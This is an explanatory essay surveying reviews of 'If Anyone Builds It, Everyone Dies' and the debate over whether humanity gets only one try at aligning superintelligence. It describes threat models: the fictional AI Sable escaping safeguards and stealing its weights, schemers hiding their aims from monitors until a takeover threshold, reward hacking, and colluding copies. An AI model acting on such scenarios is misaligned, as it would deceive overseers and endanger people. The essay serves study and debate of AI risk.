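# The critique that "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" ignores iterative and AI-assisted alignment

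## What does the book argue, and what do its critics say is missing?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a book for general readers about the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. It was published on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made with today's methods would kill every human being, and they call for an immediate halt to its development. Both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky founded in 2000, under another name, to build a superintelligence. According to Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, he soon became more concerned with the risks and rebuilt the organisation around them. Soares joined in 2014 and is now its president.

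Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They do not claim that existing chatbots could do this. They also give no date for superintelligence, and say only that somebody will predictably develop it at some point, as Jakub Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. They are very confident in their thesis. In his *Book Review* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander puts MIRI's own estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity at around 95 to 99 per cent. He writes that most people in AI safety, himself included, would say 5, 15 or 30.

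Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity lacks a solution to alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour what its developers intend, even when the system could get away with something else. *A Cursed Problem*, the chapter on alignment in their online supplement, defines it more practically as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without causing a catastrophe. They think even this modest standard is far out of reach.

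### The argument in three parts

In the first part, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would be misaligned. To make a large language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers, called "weights", in a mathematical structure and run a fairly simple procedure that adjusts them over trillions of words of text. Nobody writes the rules that the finished system follows, and nobody can read them off the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted". They add that training for success tends to produce something that acts as if it had goals. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but it defends its pieces and lays traps, and they are willing to say that it wants to win in that sense.

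Good behaviour in training is compatible with many different goals. The book supports this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but it did so by giving them a taste for sweet food and for sex, and their descendants invented sucralose and contraception. *IABIED Book Review* (2026), a survey of the arguments on the forum LessWrong (IABIED abbreviates the book's title), describes a laboratory case that the book does not use. In 2022 researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game and always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. Fetching the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the training could not favour one goal over the other.

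From there the authors reason that a superintelligence would end up with goals that nobody chose, and that for almost any such goal, the most efficient way to pursue it would leave no place for humans. They assume the AI would be indifferent to humans, not malicious. Critics have attacked both steps. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause the process, try clever test cases and make changes.

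Part two tells a story in which a company trains an AI called Sable that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Sable gets around its safeguards, steals its own weights, runs a copy that no one monitors and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a superintelligence and remakes the planet. The authors offer this as one possible course of events. Their argument doesn't depend on the details, because they think an opponent with much better general planning ability has many ways to win. Kraus objects that the people in the story are remarkably passive, since the company does no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years.

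In part three, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they think current plans will fail. They compare alignment with space probes (faults often show up only after launch), nuclear reactors (a runaway reaction moves faster than its operators can respond) and computer security (an intelligent adversary looks for every gap). The comparisons rest on the one-try premise, the claim that the first serious failure to align an AI able to kill or disempower humanity cannot be corrected. Yudkowsky and Soares call the period when AI could not kill everyone if it tried "Before", and the period when it could "After". Alignment methods can be tested only Before but have to work After. They liken today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who had grand principles but little understanding of their materials.

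The book therefore argues that no one should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier notes that the largest training runs at the time used tens of thousands. The book also calls for a ban on publishing research into more efficient AI techniques, and for treaties to enforce both rules worldwide, by bombing data centres as a last resort. Transformer's *Book Review*, by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, retells the book's analogy for why we should act at once, in which AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one before, but the top rung kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top.

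### The missing premise

Years of increasingly capable AI systems may come before superintelligence, and the book's critics see two main uses for those years. The first is iterative alignment, in which developers test their alignment methods on each generation of AI and fix the failures they find before the next. Its value depends on transfer, which is how well lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones in new conditions. The second is AI-assisted alignment, in which AI systems do some or most of the research needed to align more capable ones. If AI takes over enough of this research, the result is a handoff, the point at which people leave the work of aligning later systems to AI. Scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers in order to pursue them later, threatens both approaches because a scheming system could pass the tests and sabotage the research. A fast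 takeoff, a rapid jump in AI ability from below human level to far above it, would also threaten both by leaving little time for either.

The most careful statement of what the book omits comes from someone who liked much of it. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025) he complains that they move between the thesis with its condition and the bare title as if the two were the same. To get from one to the other, he argues, they need something like this:

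1. If anyone built superintelligence with current techniques, in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. Superintelligence may arrive in a very different world. It could be decades away, fairly powerful AI may have been around for some time by then, and researchers may have far more experience in getting AI systems to do things.
3. These differences do not matter for the outcome.
4. Therefore, if anyone builds it, everyone dies.

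Shlegeris is "quite sympathetic" to the opening claim about a world like today's, but he rejects the claim that differences between today's world and the one in which superintelligence arrives do not matter. He says the authors are confident of this second claim, yet the book contains almost nothing on it, or even on the prospect of a changed world. One could also reach the book's conclusion by assuming that the world will have changed little, either because superintelligence comes very soon or because weaker AI has negligible effects. Shlegeris made that argument about five years earlier, before he began to change his mind about the speed of takeoff. He does not think the authors are making it now, because they take no position on timing and do not want to claim that weaker AI will be unimportant.

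The argument depends heavily on what "anything remotely like current techniques" covers. If it covers every refinement of today's training that researchers might reach through ten more years of trial and error, the thesis already includes the claim that those years will not help, and that claim needs a defence. If it covers only the methods of 2025, the thesis is easier to accept, but it leaves open whether the methods of 2035 would work, and the title claims more than the authors have argued for. Shlegeris has found a real gap on either reading.

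A gap in the book's argument does not refute its conclusion, however. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Shlegeris does not say what he expects the important differences to be. This is largely true of the review. Shlegeris does say that researchers will by then be much more used to seeing AI systems take unintended actions with noticeably bad consequences, and that the path to superintelligence offers many opportunities to reduce the risk, but he refers readers to earlier debates for the details. One commenter on the review raised a further difficulty. They expected the spread of AI to create so much economic momentum that stopping would become harder just when the systems became really dangerous. In that case, the differences could make the situation worse.

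### What Shlegeris accepts

Shlegeris calls the first two parts of the book the best available explanation for a general audience of the basic case for misalignment risk. He praises the treatment of evolution, though he thinks it leaves out a number of disanalogies. His one quibble with the Sable story is that a real company would probably have scaled the system up gradually. He has reservations even about the book's conditional thesis. He thinks the arguments are much stronger for a vastly superhuman AI than for one that only just counts as superintelligent. He also thinks it is unclear whether an AI that took over would kill everyone, and he suggests that one barely able to take over might kill more people than a far stronger one, because it might have no other way to get their resources.

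He thinks the third part ranges from okay to awful and would plausibly tell readers to skip it. He dislikes the chip proposals and finds that the brief argument against AI-assisted alignment doesn't address the most thoughtful versions of the idea. Still, he recommends the book to lay readers. He would have fully agreed with the weaker claim that humanity's survival is in doubt, that society should demand an extremely low probability of extinction from AI developers, and that developers are not on track to provide it. In a later comment, he said he had come to see the wrongness of the core thesis as a bigger problem, and was annoyed that people who recommend the book must keep adding that its case is overblown.

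One reader defended the third part in the comments. The reader thought it too demanding to fault the book for ignoring plans that nobody had published, a point Shlegeris had already partly conceded, and called chapter 11's comparison with alchemy basically correct. Having read or skimmed nearly every AI safety paper of 2024, the reader argued that alignment research has no principled understanding of anything and will not mature in time to get certain crucial problems right on the first attempt. The reader took Shlegeris to dispute only the claim about time, and restated his position as a hope of going in about three years, with AI's help, from alchemy to a moon landing that works on the first try. The reader wrote that people who hear of such a plan should be very worried, even if on reflection it is "only moderately crazy".

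The comment puts the burden of proof on those who expect a field in its infancy to mature in three years, and many people would agree that they ought to explain how. But it does not supply the premise that Shlegeris says is missing, because his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about how much AI systems could speed up the research.

In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published by the magazine *The Argument*, the journalist Kelsey Piper says the book relies on two premises it barely argues for: that no one can soon build a superintelligence without long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. One of the three questions Kraus considers unsettled is what happens before the first superhuman AI. A commenter on Shlegeris's review compared its complaints with those of Piper and the philosopher William MacAskill and could not find one that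 all three plainly shared. The closest was that the book is not explicit or convincing enough about iterative alignment. Shlegeris replied that the three hold similar positions and had merely emphasized different disagreements.

### Where to read the reviews and replies

The reviews appeared between September 2025 and January 2026.

- *Asterisk*: Collier (September 2025) shares the general worry about AI takeover but finds the book incoherent, and thinks the one-try premise needs a fast takeoff that the authors hardly defend.
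- LessWrong: Shlegeris (17 September 2025) recommends the book and rejects its thesis. The comments are worth reading as well.
- LessWrong: Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, expects alignment to improve step by step as AI does.
- LessWrong: *IABIED Book Review* (24 January 2026) collects arguments on both sides and concentrates on whether alignment is as hard as the authors think.
- Substack: Alexander (September 2025; the podcast version is dated the 12th) is positive about the book, though his own sympathies lie with incremental measures.
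- Substack: Mowshowitz recommends the book warmly but would insert "probably" into its title. His two round-ups, *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* and the sequel of 23 September 2025, are the quickest way into the wider debate.
- Transformer: Hashim agrees that the climbing must stop at some point, but finds the prose a chore and the policy demands poorly explained.
- *The Argument*: Piper thinks no company should be allowed to build superintelligence, and remains unsure whether alignment is as hopeless as the authors claim.
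- EA Forum: the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 per cent. He gets there by multiplying the chances that five separate safeguards fail (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8), and he regards even that figure as insane.
- EA Forum: Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (25 November 2025) treat the book as the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, and criticise it as such.
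- *Lawfare*: Kraus (5 December 2025) considers the thesis unproven and thinks it far too early for sceptics to declare victory.
- The authors' side: the online supplement answers objections chapter by chapter. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has replied to Bentham's Bulldog and, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, to Collier, where he denies that a fast takeoff is a key plank of MIRI's case.

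## Does humanity get only one try?

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the gap between Before and After as the central difficulty of alignment. In chapter 10 of the book, they say that Before, the AI is small and weak and cannot get onto the internet or improve itself. After, they argue, every alignment method must already be working, "because if a superintelligence tries to kill us it will succeed".

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page of the book's online supplement, adds that After begins once some AI, or group of AIs, both has a realistic option of killing everyone and recognizes it. The page compares the problem to judging whether a co-worker called Bob would make a safe dictator of your country. You could make him mock dictator of your town first, but the townspeople would be watching and could still beat him up, so his good behaviour there would be little evidence of what he would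 do with an army. Researchers could also trick a weak AI into believing that it had the means to take over, but they would then be testing an AI dumb enough to fall for fake weapons, and would still not know how one with real weapons behaves.

The premise is narrower than the phrase "only one try" suggests. It allows for any number of correctable failures beforehand, and it doesn't specify how quickly Before becomes After or how much engineers can learn Before. This is why the chapter uses the comparison with space probes. Engineers can simulate and test a probe on the ground for years, but they can adjust very little after the launch, and the flight will differ from the tests in some respect. By its end, the chapter has extended the comparison to alchemists in the year 1100 building a nuclear reactor that has to work in deep space on the first try.

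### Does the premise need a fast takeoff?

Collier thinks the argument that humanity gets only one try depends on a fast takeoff. If AI progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she argues that "we'll have more than one shot at the goal", because today's systems will resemble later ones closely enough for people to learn from them. She finds only two sentences on fast takeoff in the book's introduction and no defence of it anywhere. She adds that Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and that it has spent plenty of time there. She reports that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of her review, told her his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagrees.

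In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI objected, much as Collier had, that AI abilities have grown continuously, so people will have more than one chance to get alignment right. Yudkowsky gave his reason for disagreeing in a reply under the review. He wrote that Before is when you can observe your failures and learn from them, and After is when "failure kills the observer". He added that "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them."

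In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms argues that humanity gets only one try, and compares the situation to an asteroid detected so late that there is time for a single attempt to deflect it. Humanity's experience with spacecraft would help, but a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible. Harms agrees that a long, slow period of exposure to weaker AI would also help. He likens it to beating low-level enemies in a role-playing game before meeting the final boss, which is practice on related and probably easier goals. An AI that tries to take over and fails may teach people something, but it gives them no experience of an AI strong enough to succeed. He also notes that Sable, the AI in the book's story, cannot improve itself much until humanity has already lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story that way to show that they did not need an intelligence explosion.

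The asteroid comparison is slightly misleading because time limits the number of attempts to stop an asteroid. With earlier warning, people could send one mission, study the result and send another. A misaligned superintelligence would itself prevent a second attempt, however many years its makers had set aside for it.

In the comments on Harms's reply, Collier conceded that she had been wrong to describe the book as relying on a runaway intelligence explosion. But she still thinks its argument needs a radical break between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors. In the story, the engineers leave Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and by the end it is able and willing to escape. A defender of the book objected that, apart from a few upgrades to its algorithms, Sable merely had more of the abilities that earlier systems had. Collier asked, with good reason, why the lessons from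 the failures of Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1 wouldn't help contain Sable if its conduct is a stronger version of what they were already doing. A later commenter disputed several details of her plot summary but accepted that it was fair to criticise the story as discontinuous.

She also doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could take over. Biological engineering, for example, might need long rounds of real experiments, no matter how intelligent the designer is. There may be a wide range of ability in which AI outperforms human experts but still cannot overthrow humanity, and what happens in that range depends on how people respond. She would have accepted the claim that superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing us all, but she objects to treating that outcome as certain.

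To reject the premise itself, a critic has to claim that no AI, or combination of AIs, will ever be in a position to take over permanently. Barak does not claim this. When a commenter pressed him, he agreed that AI systems deeply built into the world's infrastructure could do damage up to extinction if they all turned malicious at once, which is the same situation as After. He denies that people would get there without first seeing increasingly large failures, and says that if it did end badly, humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all". One of Harms's commenters went further and expected AI to assume control in waves, with no single system that has to be right the first time. But a gradual loss of control can still be permanent, perhaps without any obvious moment at which to object.

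Yudkowsky and Harms are right that humanity gets no second chance after a successful takeover, even if slow progress allows more practice, and more realistic practice, beforehand. Collier is right that this alone does not make doom nearly certain. A sharp break between weak and strong AI would complete the argument, but the authors say they do not need one.

### Two lost spacecraft and a lost war

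Yudkowsky published his fullest defence of the premise, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), in May 2026. He uses "curse" to mean a lasting feature of a project that makes it unusually prone to Murphy's law, the rule that whatever can go wrong will. Each of his historical cases illustrates a different curse.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had anticipated such problems and built it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA permanently lost contact with the lander and so could not correct the mistake. Yudkowsky concludes that being able to repair a distant machine by radio is not the same as being able to walk over to it. AI developers who plan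 to retrain or shut down a faulty system are relying on a similar means of correction, and an AI that did not want to be corrected would have strong reason to disable it.

The loss of the Mars Observer was a problem of novelty. NASA launched the probe in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, could test the parts on the ground, and knew all the relevant physics. But no test on Earth could faithfully reproduce eleven months in space, and no earlier probe had been exactly like it.

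Yudkowsky makes his plainest concession to the critics when he writes, "It's not that all previous learning had no effect." He adds that with less experience the mission might have failed even sooner. It still failed, even though NASA had learned a great deal.

The Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building in 1929, is an example of a ruinous failure. Its planners had studied the First World War carefully and estimated that a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the forested Ardennes, which would leave time to move French troops there. In May 1940 the Germans came through quickly under air cover, and France fell. France could recover from losing a skirmish, but it could not lose the war and try again. Yudkowsky thinks experience did harm here, because it had made the generals confident in wrong beliefs. The invasion was gradual,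 with battalions crossing one after another, but this didn't help the French because they could not rebuild the line between one battalion and the next.

He chose all of these cases because they ended badly, which limits their value as evidence. Viking 1 landed safely on NASA's first attempt to land on Mars. As one commenter observed, Germany's plan in 1940 was also a single gamble, and it worked. Barak had already complained that the book dwells on accidents in reactors and spacecraft and leaves out all the reactors that ran properly and the spacecraft that returned safely.

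Yudkowsky agrees that engineers in such fields sometimes succeed, but says they do so mainly by attempting only what they understand well enough that it ought to work. An aerospace engineer asked to design a contagious virus that makes people immortal would refuse, because science has no good theory of what the finished virus would look like. Yet Yudkowsky thinks we understand ageing much better than we understand what goes on inside a language model. His pessimism depends far more on this comparison than on the lost spacecraft, which show only that experience, testing and good science may not be enough. He refers readers to his earlier writing for most of his argument that alignment is more like the virus than the probe.

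### Did Yudkowsky say that nothing can be learned?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky often slides from the claim that alignment must be right on the first critical try to the claim that "you can't learn anything about alignment from experimentation and failures before the critical try". Christiano agrees that there is a critical try, but he expects researchers to get a lot of feedback before it from toy models of alignment failure and from ordinary trial and error. He worries that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but does not make the scientific problem vastly harder.

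Christiano was responding in part to *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which Yudkowsky had published that June, but the text does not support a literal reading of the charge. Its third item says that people "can gather all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems" but cannot learn from a sufficiently catastrophic error once they are running more powerful ones. The preamble says that merely human science could solve the problem, given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

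Further down, though, Yudkowsky is so gloomy about the value of this information that Christiano's impression is understandable. Many of the problems of superintelligence, he writes, will not appear at safe levels of ability. Researchers might provoke some of them early, but to be safe they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them in the laboratory and find solutions that carry over to superintelligence. Even if researchers could see that a medium-strength AI was planning to kill everyone, they still would not know how to build a strong one that wasn't. Yudkowsky therefore allows for learning Before but thinks it will fall far short, so Christiano exaggerated only mildly.

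The argument resumed in the comments on *Irretrievability*. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, collected passages by Christiano, Shlegeris, the alignment researcher Sam Marks and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He said that all of them misrepresented the essay's main point, though some also made valid points. One supporter compared the critics to Bob in an imaginary exchange in which Alice asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, and Bob accuses her of underrating how sales pay rent.

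Other commenters found the passages perfectly reasonable. One checked them against the 2022 list, which three of the four had been answering, and rated Christiano's sentence 25 per cent straw man and the rest zero. Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), had only clarified that people can still learn from failures that fall short of extinction, and Habryka came to doubt whether Carlsmith belonged among the accused. Yudkowsky thinks AI companies and much of the safety field misunderstand his point because it is so devastating to their position. A commenter who had discussed it with Habryka rejected this explanation, at least for the people quoted, saying that most of them obviously understand the idea.

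Marks gave the most useful reply. He wrote that each level of AI ability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work done beforehand with weaker AI can change that probability substantially. An essay showing that people can in principle prepare for a critical try does not persuade him, because he and Yudkowsky disagree about how much the preparation helps. He seems right about where they disagree, and the essay does not establish how much preparation helps.

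### Critical tries and first tries

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defined "first" and "critical" separately in another comment on the essay's use of "first critical try". A try is critical if failure would be unacceptable, which for superintelligence means that nobody could undo it. Carlsmith ties his own version to the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. A try is a first if it differs in important ways from everything tried before, and this is a matter of degree. Putting a rocket into orbit when nothing has yet reached space is much more of a first than flying astronauts to the International Space Station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip safely, although the astronauts' lives still depend on that flight.

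The distinction between a first try and a critical one matters because the situation is this dangerous only when a try is both. People often survive failed first tries, and they routinely succeed at critical ones when conditions are familiar. Kokotajlo expects at least one try to be both. An AI running a company's research could deceive its makers and take over. Its training, what it has learned since, and its ability to tell a test from real use will probably differ from those of the systems they tested. The question of transfer is how far these differences make the lessons from earlier systems unreliable.

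Developers might be able to make the attempt less of a first by running large, realistic tests of very similar situations, if they could also keep the AI from recognising them as tests. They might also make it less critical by adding layers of monitoring and redundancy, so that one failure is survivable, and by giving AIs something to gain from cooperating. One commenter put much of their remaining hope in interpretability, the study of an AI's internal workings, because catching a scheming system in time turns a critical failure into an ordinary one. The reply was that a company that caught its system scheming would keep going anyway, for fear that OpenAI would catch up.

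In several war games at the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo has seen mildly superhuman AIs tell their companies' chief executives that they could not reliably align the next generation and needed to slow down. The executives overruled them. How people act when playing executives is weak evidence of how real executives would act, but monitoring makes a failure correctable only if someone acts on the warning.

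Yudkowsky would say that all such safeguards are like an aeroplane's wings, which work against its weight without removing it. The supplement makes a similar point about plans for several superintelligences to police one another, which would also have to work the first time. This is a fair warning against assuming that having a safeguard settles the matter. But aeroplanes fly despite their weight, and we cannot work out from the premise how much risk a given set of safeguards would leave.

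### How repeated tries add up

There may also be more than one critical try. Kokotajlo expects each generation of AI systems to build the next. An aligned generation could still build a misaligned one, because making the next AI smarter will at first be easier than making it robustly aligned. The critical tries end when some generation finds an alignment method that works for all later ones, or when a try fails.

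Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the chance of failure at each try, given that the earlier ones succeeded. The chance that every try succeeds is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, and the total risk is one minus that product. Kokotajlo guesses that a single first critical try would have about a two-thirds chance of success if the usual human optimism were the only handicap. Two such tries, if independent, give a total risk of 1 − (2/3 × 2/3) = 5/9, or about 56 per cent. The table extends this calculation with illustrative figures, which are not estimates of the real risk.

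| Risk at each try | After one try | After two | After five | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 every time | 33% | 56% | 87% | nearly certain failure |
| 1/3, then halving each time | 33% | 44% | 52% | 53% |
| 1/20 every time | 5% | 10% | 23% | nearly certain failure |
| 1/20, then halving each time | 5% | 7% | 9% | 10% |

A constant risk on each try, however small, leads to failure if the tries go on long enough. If the risk halves each time, the total risk can never exceed twice that of the first try, so it depends almost entirely on how dangerous the first try is. The total also depends on whether the tries are independent. If two tries each carry a one-in-three risk and rely on the same methods, success in the first is some evidence that the methods work, and the total risk falls somewhere between 33 and 56 per cent.

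Kokotajlo raises his starting guess considerably to account for the poor scientific understanding of AI, the secrecy of the companies and, above all, the race between them. He puts the chance of failure at something like 80 or 90 per cent if the companies proceed with their current plans, though he admits he has no good way of calculating it. His overall estimate of doom is lower, because governments might agree on rules that remove some of these handicaps.

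None of these handicaps follows from the one-try premise. The premise is a strong reason to demand far better evidence of safety than for a product that can be recalled, and to distrust any plan that relies on repairing the damage later, but it doesn't show how likely failure is. One reader of the essay asked whether there is any extinction threat for which humanity gets more than one shot. The question matters because a premise that holds for so many threats can't show that this one will probably be fatal. Someone who gives the first critical try a one in twenty chance of failure, and expects each success to make the next try safer, can fully accept the premise and still put the total risk at about 10 per cent. That would still be an appalling risk to take with everyone's lives, but it is far below the near-certainty in the book's title.

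## Can lessons from weaker AI carry over to superintelligence?

The danger of the first critical try depends largely on how closely that AI resembles its predecessors. Boaz Barak expects a close resemblance. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* and the discussion below it, he describes AI development as a sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more. He doesn't think any one of them will mark the arrival of superintelligence. An AI that matches a person's exam score may be much better or worse than that person at a related job, so different skills will pass the human level at different times.

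### Barak's sequence of models

Barak accepts that alignment could fail. If it does, he expects models to develop a tendency to act covertly for their own ends, and he expects that tendency to change gradually from one model to the next. He thinks such models would do visible harm long before they could kill everyone, so a catastrophe would come only after many earlier failures. Those failures range in severity, starting with ones possible today, such as an attacker tricking a model into leaking private data. In cybersecurity, AI would first match a top expert of 2025, then a top hacking team, then the best national agencies, and the defenders would have AI as well.

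He thinks this could happen. He also believes that current alignment methods will not scale, so he is counting on new, better methods as well as warnings. One commenter doubted that the failures would grow in size at all. Current methods make very large failures rarer without ruling them out, so the first very large one need not follow a series of medium-sized ones.

Another commenter asked whether Barak hoped that success with easier problems, such as stopping users from talking a model out of its safety rules, would show how to prevent a takeover. Barak answered that nobody has to make that leap at once, because lessons from the first n problems only have to hold for problem n + 1. This is reasonable, but a method can lose a little reliability at every step, and at some step the AI gains an option that none of its predecessors had. The commenter mentioned reward hacking, in which a model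 learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Training a model to raise a score often improves it at first, but too much can make it worse. Barak agreed that problems can grow with scale, but he expects researchers to see it happening.

Researchers may have less time to study each level than he assumed. He based the gaps between levels on the evaluator METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In 2025 he assumed this length was quadrupling every year, or doubling every six months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold rise each year. Growth at that rate can still be continuous, but it gives researchers only 60 per cent of the time he assumed to study each level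 before the next arrives.

Barak thinks a real break could come only from recursive self-improvement, in which each model trains a better successor with less computing power. Even then, he doesn't expect it to happen overnight. If the first model took eight months to train and each successor took half as long as the one before, the whole series would take sixteen months. Researchers would have only about two weeks while the fifth model trained, though. In late 2025, he saw no sign that AI was moving toward such self-improvement.

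### Bob's career

Barak objected that Bob, whom Yudkowsky and Soares imagine as mock dictator of a town, would gain power gradually rather than go straight to ruling the country. He would begin as an assistant with tasks that take minutes, then hours, days and months. He would become an intern, a senior employee and a manager of other Bobs, then perhaps a real mayor and the ruler of a province. For the story to end badly without warning, every Bob would have to seem perfectly helpful until someone made the Bobs dictators of the world, and hide his intentions every time while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds this logically possible but highly unlikely.

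Barak is right that real AI systems will have significant power, and chances to abuse it, well before they could take over. But a mayor still answers to the courts and the army, so a Bob who wants to rule the country has good reason to run the town well. This takes little skill at deception, because he only has to do his job. Barak's point about mistakes is therefore strong if Bob is tempted by small abuses along the way, but much weaker if he wants only what a dictator can have.

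In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine researchers who understand an AI well enough to put it, in the laboratory, into the state of mind it would have if it could really take over. Whether the two states match depends on whether the researchers' theory of how the AI thinks is right, and the first real test of that theory would come when the AI could betray them. If the AI has meanwhile grown much smarter, or built successors that work differently, the researchers also need a theory of how such minds change.

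Yudkowsky and Soares also don't expect people to make good use of the failures they do see. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another page of the supplement, describes OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a carbon-fibre submersible. OceanGate put sensors on the hull and cited them when people said it would fail. In 2018 its director of marine operations warned that the design was unsafe and that monitoring was not enough, and the company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at OceanGate treated it as an emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

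The OceanGate story also fits Barak's view, since the company had several chances and missed them. Yudkowsky and Soares also conclude from it that sensors are of little use without a mature theory of what the readings mean, which they think AI researchers lack. Barak doubts that control requires so much understanding. Nobody fully understands the tens of millions of lines of code in Microsoft Windows, which is why people still discover security holes in it, yet engineers can shape it and the world can use it. The comparison is helpful for ordinary faults but less so for scheming, because a scheming AI would try to hide its faults from the engineers.

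### Why failures might not show

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake and let people shut it down, so any earlier disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described a more precise version of this worry in a comment on Barak's review, though he broadly agrees with Barak that researchers will probably be able to study schemers in advance. Suppose that AIs above some level of ability, X, can reliably hide their scheming, but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study schemers only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y.

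Schemers that get caught may also differ in important ways from those that don't. Testing AIs just below X helps less than one might hope, because if a new method makes the signs of scheming disappear, researchers can't tell whether it removed the scheming or made the AI slightly better at hiding it.

Greenblatt's example works only if schemers are willing to wait. Barak thinks a model is unlikely to care only about taking over, identify with its successors, and lie low for the sake of a model several generations later. Greenblatt asked whether Barak would change his mind if all schemers were perfectly allied. Barak replied that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but that researchers can still learn something about them from current models, even if they learn that the problem is getting worse. Greenblatt suggested a partial remedy: creating schemers whose goals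 conflict with those of other AIs, so that they have less reason to wait and more reason to take risks or accept a deal. He doesn't think the field is on track to do this work in time.

Another commenter gave a numerical example of how steady growth in an AI's ability could end in a sudden change of behaviour. The AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act only when the estimate reaches 23 per cent. It behaves perfectly for 22 days, giving no warning, and tries to take over on day 23.

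A cautious company might try to provoke a takeover attempt early. If it could trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five percentage points, the AI would act on day 18, when its real chance was 18 per cent, and the company would probably stop it and learn something. The commenter saw many problems with this plan. Nobody knows an AI's threshold, or whether it decides in this way at all. If the threshold is 99 per cent, the same trick provokes an attempt with a 94 per cent chance of success. Companies also struggle to measure what their models can do, and in 2025 several could say only that their best models might help a novice make a biological weapon. The experiments are dangerous too. If each carries an independent 18 per cent risk of a takeover, four carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.82⁴, or about 55 per cent.

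Barak objected that this example treats AI as a single agent that cares only about taking over. He argued that there would be many copies of each model, and several companies with comparable models. Even if every copy calculated its chances correctly, people would catch some of those that tried to escape. An AI could rule out being caught only by treating detection as infinitely bad, in which case it would never try to escape.

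Running many copies of a model makes exposure more likely, but mainly if the copies act independently. If 300 copies each had an independent 1 per cent chance of giving themselves away, the chance that at least one did so would be about 95 per cent. But copies of one model share the same weights and will tend to make the same calculation, so if one waits, the others probably will too. Barak's point about rival companies is stronger, because their models are more likely to differ in when they would act. A model that acted too early could alert people to the danger, although its failure would not reveal which of the others were waiting.

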